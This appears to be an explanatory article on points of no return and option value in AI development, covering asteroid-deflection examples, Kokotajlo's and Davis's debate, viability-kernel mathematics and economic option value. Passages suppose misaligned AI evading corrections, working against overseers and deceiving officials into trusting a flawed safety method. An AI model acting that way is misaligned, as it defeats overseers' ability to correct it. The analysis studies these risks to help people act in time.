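# Points of no return and option value in AI development

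## What is a point of no return in AI development?

A point of no return is the time after which a specified group can no longer prevent a given bad outcome with the actions open to it. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), the outcome is usually a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or a catastrophe that results from such a loss. The point of no return may come years before the outcome. Anyone who hopes to prevent the outcome has to act before that point, but its date is much harder to observe than the date of the outcome.

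Asteroid deflection is a simple example of a point of no return, since engineers can calculate most of it. A planetary-defence exercise in April 2021 used an invented asteroid, 2021 PDC, which astronomers discover on 19 April and which may hit the Earth on 20 October. In *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021) worked out what a space agency could do in those six months. A push on the day of discovery would have to change the asteroid's speed by 25.5 centimetres per second to make it miss. But a spacecraft could not reach it until about three months before impact, when the change would have to be 65.9 centimetres per second because the asteroid would have less time to drift off course. If the asteroid were 130 metres across, this would take about 37 heavy rockets, all launched about two weeks after the discovery.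 A push that strong would also almost certainly break the asteroid up, and large pieces could stay on course for the Earth. Deflection was therefore already infeasible when astronomers discovered the asteroid.

Another option was a nuclear device, which might blast the asteroid into fragments small and scattered enough to do little harm if a rocket could leave within weeks. Barbee and colleagues, who planned the mission for the sake of discussion, pointed out that no spacecraft could launch at such short notice in 2021. The asteroid was therefore past the point of no return for the space agencies of 2021, but it would not have been for an agency with a rocket ready to launch.

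### Irreversible acts and unrecoverable situations

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful responses. The weights fit in a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model, modify it or copy it at almost no cost. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access over the internet. Others publish it, and their models are called open-weight models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes an agent as an AI system that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish tasks in the world. Oversight means the people, tools and procedures that monitor AI systems and can intervene. Correction means changing, restricting or shutting down a system, or changing course on AI altogether, after someone finds a problem. A system is misaligned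 when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because other people keep their copies even if the developer takes down the page, and nobody can make them give those copies back. An action or change is irreversible in this sense if no one can undo it at acceptable cost. Such an action also uses up what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open because one may know more later. It does not necessarily make the situation unrecoverable, which would mean that no available course of action leads back to an acceptable state. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the misuse of open-weight models as particularly hard to prevent and trace, and recommends ways to cope with the consequences, including stronger critical infrastructure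 and tools that detect AI-generated content. If these measures work, a society can cope with the release of a model's weights even though it cannot undo it.

A situation can also become unrecoverable without any irreversible act. A hospital that hands its staff rota to an AI system can hand it back to a person next month. Suppose it then does the same with billing, ordering and triage, and over ten years the people who knew how to do the work retire. The hospital could have reversed any one of these steps at the time, but it may end up unable to go back and survive. In the asteroid example, waiting was enough to make the situation unrecoverable. Mathematicians call the safe side of a point of no return a viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some sequence of available actions keeps a system within acceptable limits forever.

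AI development may have points of no return partly because AI systems improve quickly. If a correction takes two years to agree on, the systems in use by then may be far more capable than the ones that prompted it. Copying adds to the problem, because a dangerous ability that one company keeps to itself may soon appear in a model that anyone can download. According to the second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* puts the lag at only a few months. Developers don't fully control closed models either. In tests that the International AI Safety Report cites, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

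Dependence on AI can also make it hard to turn back. Once a bank or a ministry runs on AI, switching it off is disruptive. Some writers therefore distinguish a hard point of no return, where AI systems can stop people from turning them off, from a soft one, where people no longer want to. Dependence is grounds for suspicion, but it is not necessarily harmful. People cannot give up electricity either, and hardly anyone regards that as a catastrophe. Dependence on AI becomes dangerous when the systems serve aims that the people relying on them would reject.

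### Kokotajlo's definition

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defined the point of no return as the day when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Many later posts on AI forecasting refer to this definition. Kokotajlo, who afterwards worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, was writing about career planning. If AI systems will take over the world in fifteen years, a career plan that needs fifteen years to produce results is too slow, because the point of no return comes before the takeover. It might also come years before the milestones that forecasters usually try to predict, such as a doubling of world output within four years, or the deployment of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can).

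Kokotajlo illustrated this with three worlds in which it is too late even though no AI system has taken control. In one, a laboratory has built a superhuman agent but has not released it. Nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue the aims its makers intend. Other groups will soon have their own version, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy it, and the only defense against a misaligned AGI would be another misaligned AGI. AI might still need years to take control.

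In another of these worlds, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, though no superhuman system exists. Their abilities advance faster than safety research, and they are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

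In the remaining scenario, AI is good at persuasion and little else. Ideological factions with more money and data have the best persuasion tools, every question has become tribal, and there is no hope of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the people worried about the risk have fallen apart as a community or become worse at seeking the truth.

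These examples are not equally convincing. The story of the unreleased agent depends on an unsolved technical problem and a race, and it holds for as long as both do. The stories of entrenchment and persuasion depend on politics, where a scandal or an accident can make hopeless causes popular within months. Ideological strife is also far older than AI, so persuasion tools would have to do much more than win a following to close every route to government. But the examples do make the logical point that work on prevention can lose its chance to succeed while people are still formally in charge.

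Kokotajlo quoted Toby Ord for support. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had just published a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity loses its long-term potential through extinction or some other permanent disaster. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord put this risk at one in six for the coming century. He explained that the figure counts catastrophes by when people can still do something about them, rather than by when the event happens. In his example of an asteroid, the existential catastrophe occurs at the last moment when someone could have launched a deflection programme or started to store enough food, and the deaths come afterwards.

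That "or" matters because the two last moments fall on different dates. Ord remarks in the same interview that no known method could deflect an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction, since a rock ten kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one that is one kilometre across. Deflecting such an asteroid would never have been possible, but the last date for storing food might still lie ahead. Ord and Kokotajlo also differ over who loses. Ord means humanity as a whole, while Kokotajlo means the people who work on AI risk. Those people could lose all their influence while some government that never listened to them could still prevent the worst outcome.

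Later in 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return could easily come before growth in world output speeds up, which forecasters often treat as the sign that AI has begun to transform the world. A misaligned system might only need to neutralise its opponents, for instance by helping convince officials that the flawed safety method used on it had worked. That could take less time than designing new products and building the factories to make them. Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up strongly until about 1850. Nobody in the year 1000 could have predicted whose culture would dominate the world, but in Kokotajlo's reading it was fairly clear by 1700, and other peoples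 could do little about it.

Kokotajlo rightly warns against relying on the analogy. Most of those territories later became independent, so European rule was not permanent, though European languages and borders have lasted. Whether the world of 1700 had passed a point of no return depends on whether one means European rule or its effects on languages and borders.

### Davis's objection

Kokotajlo acknowledged in both posts that influence might decline over a long period rather than disappear in a day, and in the earlier post that the decline might have begun years before. Zack M. Davis considered this possibility central. In the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Davis agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. Davis saw it as part of someone's planning, meaningful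 only relative to a class of interventions.

Davis gives the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose a net holds as long as the ball's momentum (its mass times its speed) stays below some value X. The ball starts from rest and gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t*, and the point of no return comes at *t* = X/9.8. (Davis speaks of force, but the formula is for momentum.) A net with X = 19.6 allows two seconds, and a net twice as strong allows four. From a height of 100 metres the ball lands after about four and a half seconds, so with X = 50 there is no point of no return before it lands. Davis concludes that nobody can look up the date first and then decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. The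 same would hold for a government that wanted to find out how much time it had and only then decide what powers over AI to acquire.

Davis also objected to the idea of a single date. A historian could record the day AI systems took over, because that would be a physical event, but the day it became too late depends on countless judgments about what might have happened otherwise. A pessimist about alignment would have to say that part of the chance was lost when OpenAI launched, part when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem, and part when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Davis thought that influence in real settings is so complicated that a sharp boundary would be surprising and would need its own explanation. On this view, the chance is lost gradually, and any single date is an approximation.

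Kokotajlo agreed with most of this but replied that the definition already contained what Davis missed. It refers to a "we", a group or even a single person, whose current influence could shrink drastically. Kokotajlo meant the loss to be measured from that current influence, so whatever was lost in 1960 is irrelevant, and the point of no return comes when most of what remains disappears. Another participant noted that the word "could" also needs limits. If it covers everything physically possible, there is never a point of no return, since somebody could always type the code of a safe superintelligence into a computer. It has to cover only actions that people know how to carry out.

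A point of no return does have to be defined relative to a class of interventions, but this requirement does little to weaken the concept. Planners of asteroid missions meet it routinely. The argument from gradual loss is harder to answer, though a quantity can change gradually and still cross a limit on a definite day. Asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example. In the spring of 2025, astronomers gave it a chance of about 4% of hitting the Moon in December 2032. (Observations in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Moon or the Earth for at least a century.) In *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated the change in velocity needed to make it miss. In the worst case, this was 0.22 centimetres per second in November 2028 and 310 centimetres per second fifty days before impact, roughly 1,400 times as much.

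Pushing an asteroid too hard can break it up. The planners' rule of thumb limits the change in its speed to a tenth of the escape velocity, the speed at which material leaves the surface for good. For an asteroid of the median estimated mass, the push needed in the worst case passes that limit at the beginning of March 2029. If the asteroid were heading for the edge of the Moon and needed only a tenth of that deflection, the date would be the middle of July 2031. For an asteroid near the lowest mass that the observations allowed, the worst-case push would always have exceeded the limit. Barbee and colleagues judged deflection impractical in any case, but found that a high-speed spacecraft launched by April 2032 could still shatter the asteroid.

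A gradual change and a fixed limit therefore give a date, even if it could shift by years depending on facts that nobody yet knows. In AI development, the ability to influence the outcome declines, but no property of materials determines how little is too little, so somebody has to choose the limit.

Kokotajlo's appeal to present influence does not solve this problem, and it creates others. If we measure the loss against whatever influence a group has today, the point of no return is always in the future, however hopeless the group's position. A group that asked about it in 2020 and again in 2026 could mean different dates by the same words. Worse, the answer to the question people most want to settle, whether it is already too late, could never be yes. It is better to ask how probable the outcome remains if the group does the best it can.

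### The four parts of a claim

A claim about a point of no return is well defined once it specifies the outcome, the actor, the actions available to that actor, and how likely the outcome must be before we call it too late. The point of no return is then the moment from which the outcome remains at least that likely, even if the actor chooses the best available action.

The outcome used to define a point of no return needs to be narrow. Kokotajlo later added a note to the original post that separates points of no return caused by AI from those that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, might cause. Forecasts about AI concern only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school has to consider all of them. Even for a single asteroid, the probability depends on how the outcome is worded. In the 2021 exercise, the chance of an impact was 5%, and the chance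 of an impact that harmed anyone was 2.6%.

A claim about a point of no return has to specify both the actor and the actions available to that actor, as Kokotajlo's story of the entrenched economy shows. The government in that story could slow AI down but does not want to, so it is not too late for the government. It is too late for a few hundred researchers who cannot change the government's mind, because slowing AI down is not an option for them. Someone who says only that "we" have passed the point may mean either actor, which leaves unclear whether the right response is persuasion or a plan that does not need the government.

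Whether a point of no return has passed also depends on what probability of disaster is acceptable. Barbee and colleagues estimated that a nuclear mission to 2021 PDC, had a rocket been ready, would have cut the chance of impact from 5% to about 1.8%. On the day of the discovery, an official willing to accept a 2% chance would have said there was still time, while one who insisted on 1% would have said it was already too late, even if they agreed about the asteroid, the rocket and the bomb. In Kokotajlo's definition, the word "significantly" stands in for this threshold.

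## How can an unrecoverable state be defined mathematically?

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that have to stay within limits. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed it with collaborators, and researchers have since applied it to fisheries, forests, water management and climate policy. Every claim about a point of no return has to specify an outcome, an actor and the available actions. Once these are specified, the theory gives a way to calculate where the point lies.

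A state describes everything about the system at one moment that affects its future. The state of a moving car must include its speed as well as its position, because both affect where the car will be a second later. An action is something the actor can do in a given state, such as braking. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. The failure states are the set of states the actor wants to avoid, and all other states are acceptable.

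Some acceptable states lead to failure whatever the actor does. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, ten metres from a wall across the road, has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call such states unviable in *Viability of Future Actions*. The viability kernel is the set of all other acceptable states. A related set, the capture basin of a target, contains every state from which at least one sequence of actions reaches the target in a finite time. The definition can also require the system to stay in acceptable states on the way.

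Both definitions in *Viability Theory* (Aubin, 2011) require only that one good course of action exists. A driver who still has room to brake is in the kernel, even if they are looking at a phone and won't brake. Being in the kernel means that it is not too late, which is a much weaker claim than saying things will go well.

The edge of the kernel is a point of no return, since failure is avoidable on one side and unavoidable on the other. As Massiani and colleagues point out, a system that has left the kernel may still be able to return by passing through failure. It cannot return without failing, because a route back that avoided failure would mean it had never left the kernel. A company that can no longer avoid bankruptcy, for instance, may go through it and be trading again two years later. The unrecoverable states are only those outside the capture basin of the acceptable states. Writers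 on AI risk usually have permanent failures in mind, in which case leaving the kernel makes the eventual loss permanent.

### Finding the kernel by deletion

If the number of states is finite, the kernel can be computed by hand. The first step is to list all acceptable states. The second is to delete each state from which every action leads to a state that is not on the list. These deletions may leave other states with no action that leads to a listed state, so the second step is repeated until it deletes nothing. In symbols, *K*₀ is the set of acceptable states, and *K*ₙ₊₁ consists of the states in *K*ₙ from which at least one action leads to a state in *K*ₙ.

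In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) explain that each list *K*ₙ contains the states from which the actor can avoid failure for at least *n* more steps. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the lists shrink towards the kernel even if there are infinitely many states. If the number of states is finite, the procedure always ends, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state.

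One computes the capture basin by starting with the target set and repeatedly adding every state from which some action leads into the current set, until there are no more to add.

### An illustration: the gap between capability and oversight

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we could measure, on a scale from 0 to 4, how far the abilities of AI systems exceed the ability of people and tools to oversee them. At 0, oversight has kept up. At 4, people have lost control of the systems, which counts as failure. The gap grows by 1 in each period without a correction. A correction instead lowers the gap by 2, or to 0 if it was only 1, but works only while the gap is 2 or less, because at 3 the systems can already get around it.

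| Gap now | Next gap after waiting | Next gap after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 (failure) | 4 (failure) |

The list starts with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first pass removes 3, since both actions there lead to 4. In the second pass, waiting at 2 would lead to 3, which is no longer on the list, but a correction leads to 0, so 2 stays, as do 0 and 1. This pass removes nothing, so the kernel is 0, 1 and 2. The point of no return comes when the gap goes from 2 to 3, one period before anyone loses control.

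At 0 and at 1, people can safely wait or act, but at 2 they have to act at once. Following earlier work in robotics, Massiani and colleagues measure a state's robustness by the number of actions that keep the system in the kernel. They trained software agents to reach a goal in a small grid world with a cliff, and gave them an extra reward for keeping their behaviour varied. The larger this reward, the further the agents stayed from the edge, where fewer actions were safe. Their routes became longer, but the agents withstood more random interference with their actions.

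Real corrections take time to have an effect. Suppose a correction works one period after people order it, and the gap grows by 1 in the meantime. Then the gap alone no longer describes the state, because what happens next also depends on whether an order is under way. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) recommends representing delays and inertia in general by adding variables to the state. For instance, if the crew of a boat can change its speed only gradually, the speed has to be part of the state.

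With this response lag, a gap of 3 is still lost, whether or not an order is under way. If the gap is 2 and people ordered a correction in the previous period, it takes effect now and lowers the gap to 0. If nobody ordered one, an order given now takes effect when the gap is 3, and fails. This state remains after the first pass and is removed in the second. An order given at a gap of 1 still works, because it takes effect at 2. Two worlds with a gap of 2 can therefore be on opposite sides of the boundary, and someone who measured only the gap could not tell them apart.

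Better tools move the boundary the other way. If a correction also works at 3, and does so immediately, 3 is safe as well. The table shows the largest gap at which people who have not yet ordered a correction can still avoid failure.

| | Correction works up to 2 | Correction works up to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It takes effect at once | 2 | 3 |
| It takes effect one period later | 1 | 2 |

In this model, one period of delay cancels one step of extra reach. More generally, if the gap grows by *g* per period and a correction works up to a gap of *c* and takes *L* periods, the last moment to order it is when the gap is *c* − *gL*. The lag does more harm when AI improves faster. A committee that takes one period to decide uses up one step of the margin if *g* is 1 and three steps if *g* is 3.

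The kernel also depends on who is acting. For a group of researchers who cannot order a correction, the right-hand column of the first table does not apply. The deletion procedure then removes 3, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, leaving the kernel empty. Davis was right that the date depends on the means of intervention, but one can still calculate the boundary for each set of means.

### Shelters, lakes and backwaters

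In this example, people have to keep intervening to stay in the kernel, because the gap reaches 4 from any starting point if they leave it alone. Heitzig and colleagues, most of them at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, based a classification of states on the distinction between the default dynamics, which is what happens if nobody intervenes, and intervention, which they call management. They compare humanity to the crew of a boat on a river that runs partly through the sun and partly through the dark. The crew can drift or row, but some currents are too strong to row against.

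Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, restated the classification in terms of viability kernels and capture basins, so that a computer can work out the regions. The most important ones are these:

| Region | What the actor can do from there | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in acceptable states forever without any management | Viability kernel under the default dynamics alone |
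| Glade | Reach a shelter without leaving the acceptable states | Capture basin of the shelters within the acceptable states, minus the shelters |
| Lake | Either stay in acceptable states forever by constant management, or reach a shelter by way of unacceptable states | Part of the viability kernel from which a shelter is within reach, minus shelters and glades |
| Backwater | Stay in acceptable states forever by management, but never reach a shelter | Part of the viability kernel outside the capture basin of the shelters |
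| Abyss | Reach acceptable states only a limited number of times | States that belong to no other region |
| Trench | Never reach an acceptable state again | States outside the capture basin of the acceptable states |

The full scheme also includes eddies, where a system can repeatedly return to acceptable states but never stay in them, and some states from which the system must spend time in unacceptable states before things improve. In the gap example without a lag, states 0, 1 and 2 are backwaters and state 3 is an abyss. If nothing leads out of state 4, it is a trench and therefore unrecoverable.

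Heitzig and colleagues prove that some moves between these regions are impossible. For example, a system can go from a lake to a backwater, but no action can take it back, because a shelter can be reached from a lake but not from a backwater. A system can therefore have several points of no return, and it may pass one while conditions are still desirable. Their example is a "machine world" in which people control nature down to the smallest detail. Life there could be good for as long as the control lasts, but the ecosystem has changed irreversibly and people can never stop controlling it.

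A world would be in a similar position if it stayed safe from its AI systems only because inspectors kept finding the faults in time. It would be in a lake if people could still reach a state in which the systems were safe without the inspectors, and in a backwater if they could not. People might not be able to tell which from conditions at the time.

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate the choice people face in a "lake" with a fairground ride, a large pendulum whose passengers get sick if it swings too fast. A motor can push the pendulum in one direction only. With the motor's help, the pendulum can balance almost upright, which is exciting and comfortable, but the motor has to keep intervening. Hanging at the bottom is safe even if the motor breaks down. With the motor power and speed limit in their example, however, every way down from the top involves swinging too fast for a while. The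 operator can either keep the passengers comfortable and rely on the motor forever, or make them sick once and no longer need the motor.

Kittel and colleagues add that some lakes have a deadline, after which one of the options disappears. They found one in a deliberately simple model of the world economy, whose three variables are the carbon in the atmosphere, the world's yearly output and its accumulated knowledge about renewable energy. A state is acceptable if the atmosphere holds at most 345 billion tonnes more carbon than before industrialisation and yearly output is at least 40 trillion dollars, as in 2000. They estimated the actual values around 2015 at 240 billion tonnes and 70 trillion dollars.

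The model allows two policies. People can halve the economy's basic growth rate, from 3% to 1.5% a year, or use taxes and subsidies to halve the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil fuels. Restraining growth whenever necessary could keep the world within both limits indefinitely, but the world would never stop using fossil fuels and the restraint could never end. Promoting renewables could bring the world to a shelter, where renewables are so cheap that no further policy is needed. But no combination of the two policies led from the estimated state to this shelter without crossing a limit. Kittel and colleagues concluded that, in the model, humanity had a limited time to choose.

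The classification doesn't determine which to choose, because it only divides states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A slight excess of carbon for ten years counts as unacceptable in the same way as the collapse of civilisation. Passing through unacceptable states is worth considering only if people can survive it and the shelter on the other side exists. In AI policy, a few years of lower growth might be survivable, but an uncontrolled superhuman system would not be. If the analysis shows that a system is in an abyss or a trench, Heitzig and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with less ambitious limits. A state is therefore unrecoverable only relative to some standard of what is acceptable, and people who can no longer meet one standard may still be able to meet a lower one.

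### When corrections may fail

So far we have assumed that a correction either works or doesn't. If its success is a matter of chance, we can instead ask how likely the system is to fail under the best possible policy, where a policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every state. Wang and Zhang write *V*\*(*s*) for the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve, or come arbitrarily close to, from a state *s*. The viability kernel is then the set of states where *V*\*(*s*) = 0.

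Suppose that in the gap example, again without a lag, a correction at 2 or below works nine times out of ten, and the gap grows by 1 when a correction fails. Suppose also that the gap stays at 0 once it gets there, because the overseers have found methods that keep up on their own, so 0 is a shelter. From 2, people have one attempt, so the lowest achievable chance of failure is 10%. From 1, they have two attempts, so the lowest chance is 10% of 10%, or 1%. From 3, the chance of failure is 100%.

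Only 0 is now in the kernel, so anyone who insisted on complete safety would have to say that it was too late at 1. Most people would allow some risk, so they have to choose a cut-off *a* and count every state with *V*\*(*s*) ≤ *a* as safe. The point of no return lies between 1 and 2 with a cut-off of 5%, and between 2 and 3 with a cut-off of 20%, so it depends on the tolerance for risk, as it did for the asteroid.

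These results depend heavily on the shelter at 0. Without it, people have to keep correcting forever, and eventually three corrections in a row will fail. The probability of ever failing is then 100% from every state, so no cut-off below 100% can distinguish between them. But starting from 0, failure takes 1,111 periods on average, and the chance that it happens within the first hundred is only about 8%. A claim about risk in a system without a shelter therefore needs a time limit as well as a cut-off. The calculation also gives a reason to prefer shelters to backwaters, since any constant risk, however small, becomes a near certainty if taken often enough.

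### What the calculation requires

All these results assume that the dynamics are known. When they aren't, researchers can sometimes learn them from records. Wang and Zhang trained neural networks on recorded runs of simulated robots and vehicles. In repeated passes, the networks learned to recognise states from which the recorded actions led often enough to states kept in the previous pass. Someone again has to choose the cut-off for "often enough". On 17 test tasks, the method had the lowest average safety cost of those they compared.

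If the network wrongly keeps a state in such a procedure, a later pass can still remove it, but a wrongly deleted state is never restored, and its loss may lead to the deletion of states that depended on it. Wang and Zhang therefore protect every state from which a recorded run continued safely for the required number of steps.

This approach needs many runs through similar states. Simulators can supply them, and so can hospital records, which other researchers have searched for medical dead ends. AI development has happened only once, and so far without a permanent loss of control, so a network has no examples from which to learn where such a loss becomes unavoidable.

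Even with perfectly known dynamics, the calculation is usually only approximate. Most real quantities vary continuously, so a computer has to replace the infinitely many possible states with a grid of points. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1995), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hölderian Case*, proved that kernels calculated on finite sets of points can approach the true one as the points become denser. The version that Kittel and colleagues used allows for errors by letting each action lead to any grid point close enough to the predicted one. This guarantees that the result approaches the true kernel as the grid and the time steps become finer. But on any actual grid the resulting set is generally too large, so some of the states it shows as safe are already lost.

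Even in the climate model, which has only three variables and known equations, the results depended on the method of calculation. Kittel and colleagues tested how weak the policy of restraining growth could become before the backwater disappeared. The equations put this point at a growth rate of about 2.95% a year, but on their grid the backwater seemed to vanish at about 2.8%. They also report that another group, which analysed the same model with a learning algorithm, placed the current state of the world in a glade rather than a lake. In a glade, humanity does not have to choose between lasting safety and staying within the limits.

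Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, offer a partial remedy. They divide the space of states into cells and calculate a lower and an upper bound on the safety margin that the best actions can achieve from each cell. If the lower bound is above zero, the whole cell is safe. If the actor has a finite number of actions and the upper bound is below zero, failure is unavoidable from every state in the cell. Otherwise the program leaves the cell unclassified and divides it into smaller ones. The cells that remain unclassified form a strip along the boundary between safe and unrecoverable states, which becomes narrower with more computing time.

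Tabbara and colleagues tested this on systems with up to five variables. A grid with a hundred values per variable has ten billion cells for five variables and a hundred billion billion for ten. A realistic description of AI development would probably need many more than ten variables.

Nobody has a validated model of that kind. Kittel and colleagues could measure carbon in tonnes and output in dollars. The abilities of AI systems and the quality of their oversight have no common scale, and nobody knows how large a gap between them would stop corrections from working. A kernel calculated from guesses about these quantities would have a sharp boundary, but the position of that boundary would depend on the guesses.

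The example of the boat on the river also assumes a single crew. In AI development, many companies and governments act at once, and a misaligned system might itself work against a correction. A state is safe against an opponent only if the actor has an answer to everything the opponent might do, so adding an opponent can only shrink the kernel. Mathematicians developed methods for such cases by studying games of pursuit and evasion, but these methods need a complete description of the opponent's possible moves. Overseers would have great difficulty writing one for a system more capable than they are.

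## What is option value, and when does it favour waiting?

A viability kernel is the set of states from which people can still avoid failure, but it doesn't determine how much they should give up to stay in it. A company that delays a product for another year loses a year's profit, and its customers lose a year of the product's benefits. Option value, the value of keeping a choice open, lets people compare these losses with the possible benefits of waiting.

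### From wilderness to investment

The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the idea in 1964. According to *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983), he argued that a wilderness has a value beyond the benefit economists usually count, because people who might visit it one day would pay to keep that possibility. Later writers identified this extra value with a risk premium, the amount beyond their expected benefit that people who dislike risk would pay to guarantee that they could visit at a fixed price. This premium can be negative because preservation has risks too. For example, a valley without a dam may flood, and the town below it may run short of power. For people who don't mind risk, the premium is zero, so it gives them no reason to keep the option.

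In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry found a reason to wait that does not depend on a dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher considered a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. The authorities could still log a preserved forest if they learned that it was worth little, but they could not undo the logging if they learned that the forest had been worth a great deal. As an example of what people might learn, Fisher and Krutilla describe a wild perennial relative of maize that botanists had found in a remote part of Mexico due for development. A successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, though Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural.

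Let *D* be the known value of developing the forest in the second period, and *V* the uncertain value of keeping it. People who will learn *V* before they choose can expect E[max(*V*, *D*)], where E is the average over the possible values of *V*. People who must choose without learning *V* can expect only max(E[*V*], *D*). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever some possible findings favour preservation and others favour development. If the forest is already gone, learning *V* adds nothing because no choice remains. In a yes-or-no decision, the prospect of learning can therefore strengthen the case for preservation but never weaken it. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

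Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so they count the option's value as part of the factory's cost. A factory that would probably make a profit may therefore be worth postponing.

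### Two ways to value a delay

Economists at first took quasi-option value and real option value to be the same. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, set out how they differ. Quasi-option value, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the gain from learning, given that one postpones the irreversible step. Real option value, from Dixit and Pindyck, is the gain from being able to postpone the step, compared with having to take it now or never.

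Suppose a company is considering an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of an AI model. The step is equally likely to gain the company 100 units of value or lose it 80. If the company waits one period, it will learn which. A gain or loss one period later counts for nine tenths as much (a discount factor of 0.9).

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | | 0 |
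| Act now | ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 | 10 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait, learn the outcome, and act only if it is a gain | 0.9 × (½ × 100 + ½ × 0) | 45 |

Real option value is 45 − 10 = 35, because the company would act now if it couldn't wait. Quasi-option value is 45 − 9 = 36, because it compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning. The difference of 1 is the value the company would lose by waiting if it learned nothing.

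The company should wait if real option value is positive, but quasi-option value can be positive even when acting now is better. If the possible loss were only 5, acting now would be worth 47.5 and waiting 45. Learning would add 2.25 to the value of waiting, which would not make up for the delay. Waiting can also be better when quasi-option value is smaller than the value of acting now. With a gain of 300 or a loss of 100, acting now is worth 100 and quasi-option value is only 45, yet waiting is worth 135. Traeger's rule is to act now only if that is worth more than quasi-option value plus the value of waiting without learning. In the original example, this sum is 36 + 9 = 45, while acting now is worth 10.

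Writers use these terms differently. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the difference in value between waiting and the better of the two immediate commitments. In this example, the difference is 35. It is the gain from making the decision in a better way, and the chapter warns against treating it as an extra benefit of the forest or the factory. Someone who has compared all four rows of the table already knows what to do and does not need to calculate quasi-option value.

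If the company would learn nothing by waiting, acting now has the higher expected value, 10 compared with 9. But information does not have to be perfect to justify waiting. Suppose a test predicts the outcome correctly with probability *q*, whether that outcome is good or bad. If the company waits and acts only after a favourable result, its expected value is 0.9 × ½ × (100*q* − 80(1 − *q*)), or 81*q* − 36. This is more than 10 if *q* is above about 57%, so a test only slightly better than a coin toss is enough, because acting now is worth so little.

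Delay can also cause losses. Patients may go without a treatment, or a rival may take the step first, as in a race to develop AI. Acting now is better if these losses exceed the real option value, which is 35 here, so even a large option value doesn't always justify waiting.

Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes one on tropical forest in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified some additional conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. But in a small survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over three quarters of what people would pay on average for an improvement. Results this far apart give little reason to assume that option value is generally large or small.

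### Learning by acting

The irreversibility effect depends on information arriving while people wait. Fisher and Krutilla think this is a reasonable assumption for endangered species, because research on a species requires its habitat to be intact. In other cases, people can only find out whether something works by trying it. If the company in the example learns nothing by waiting, acting now is better.

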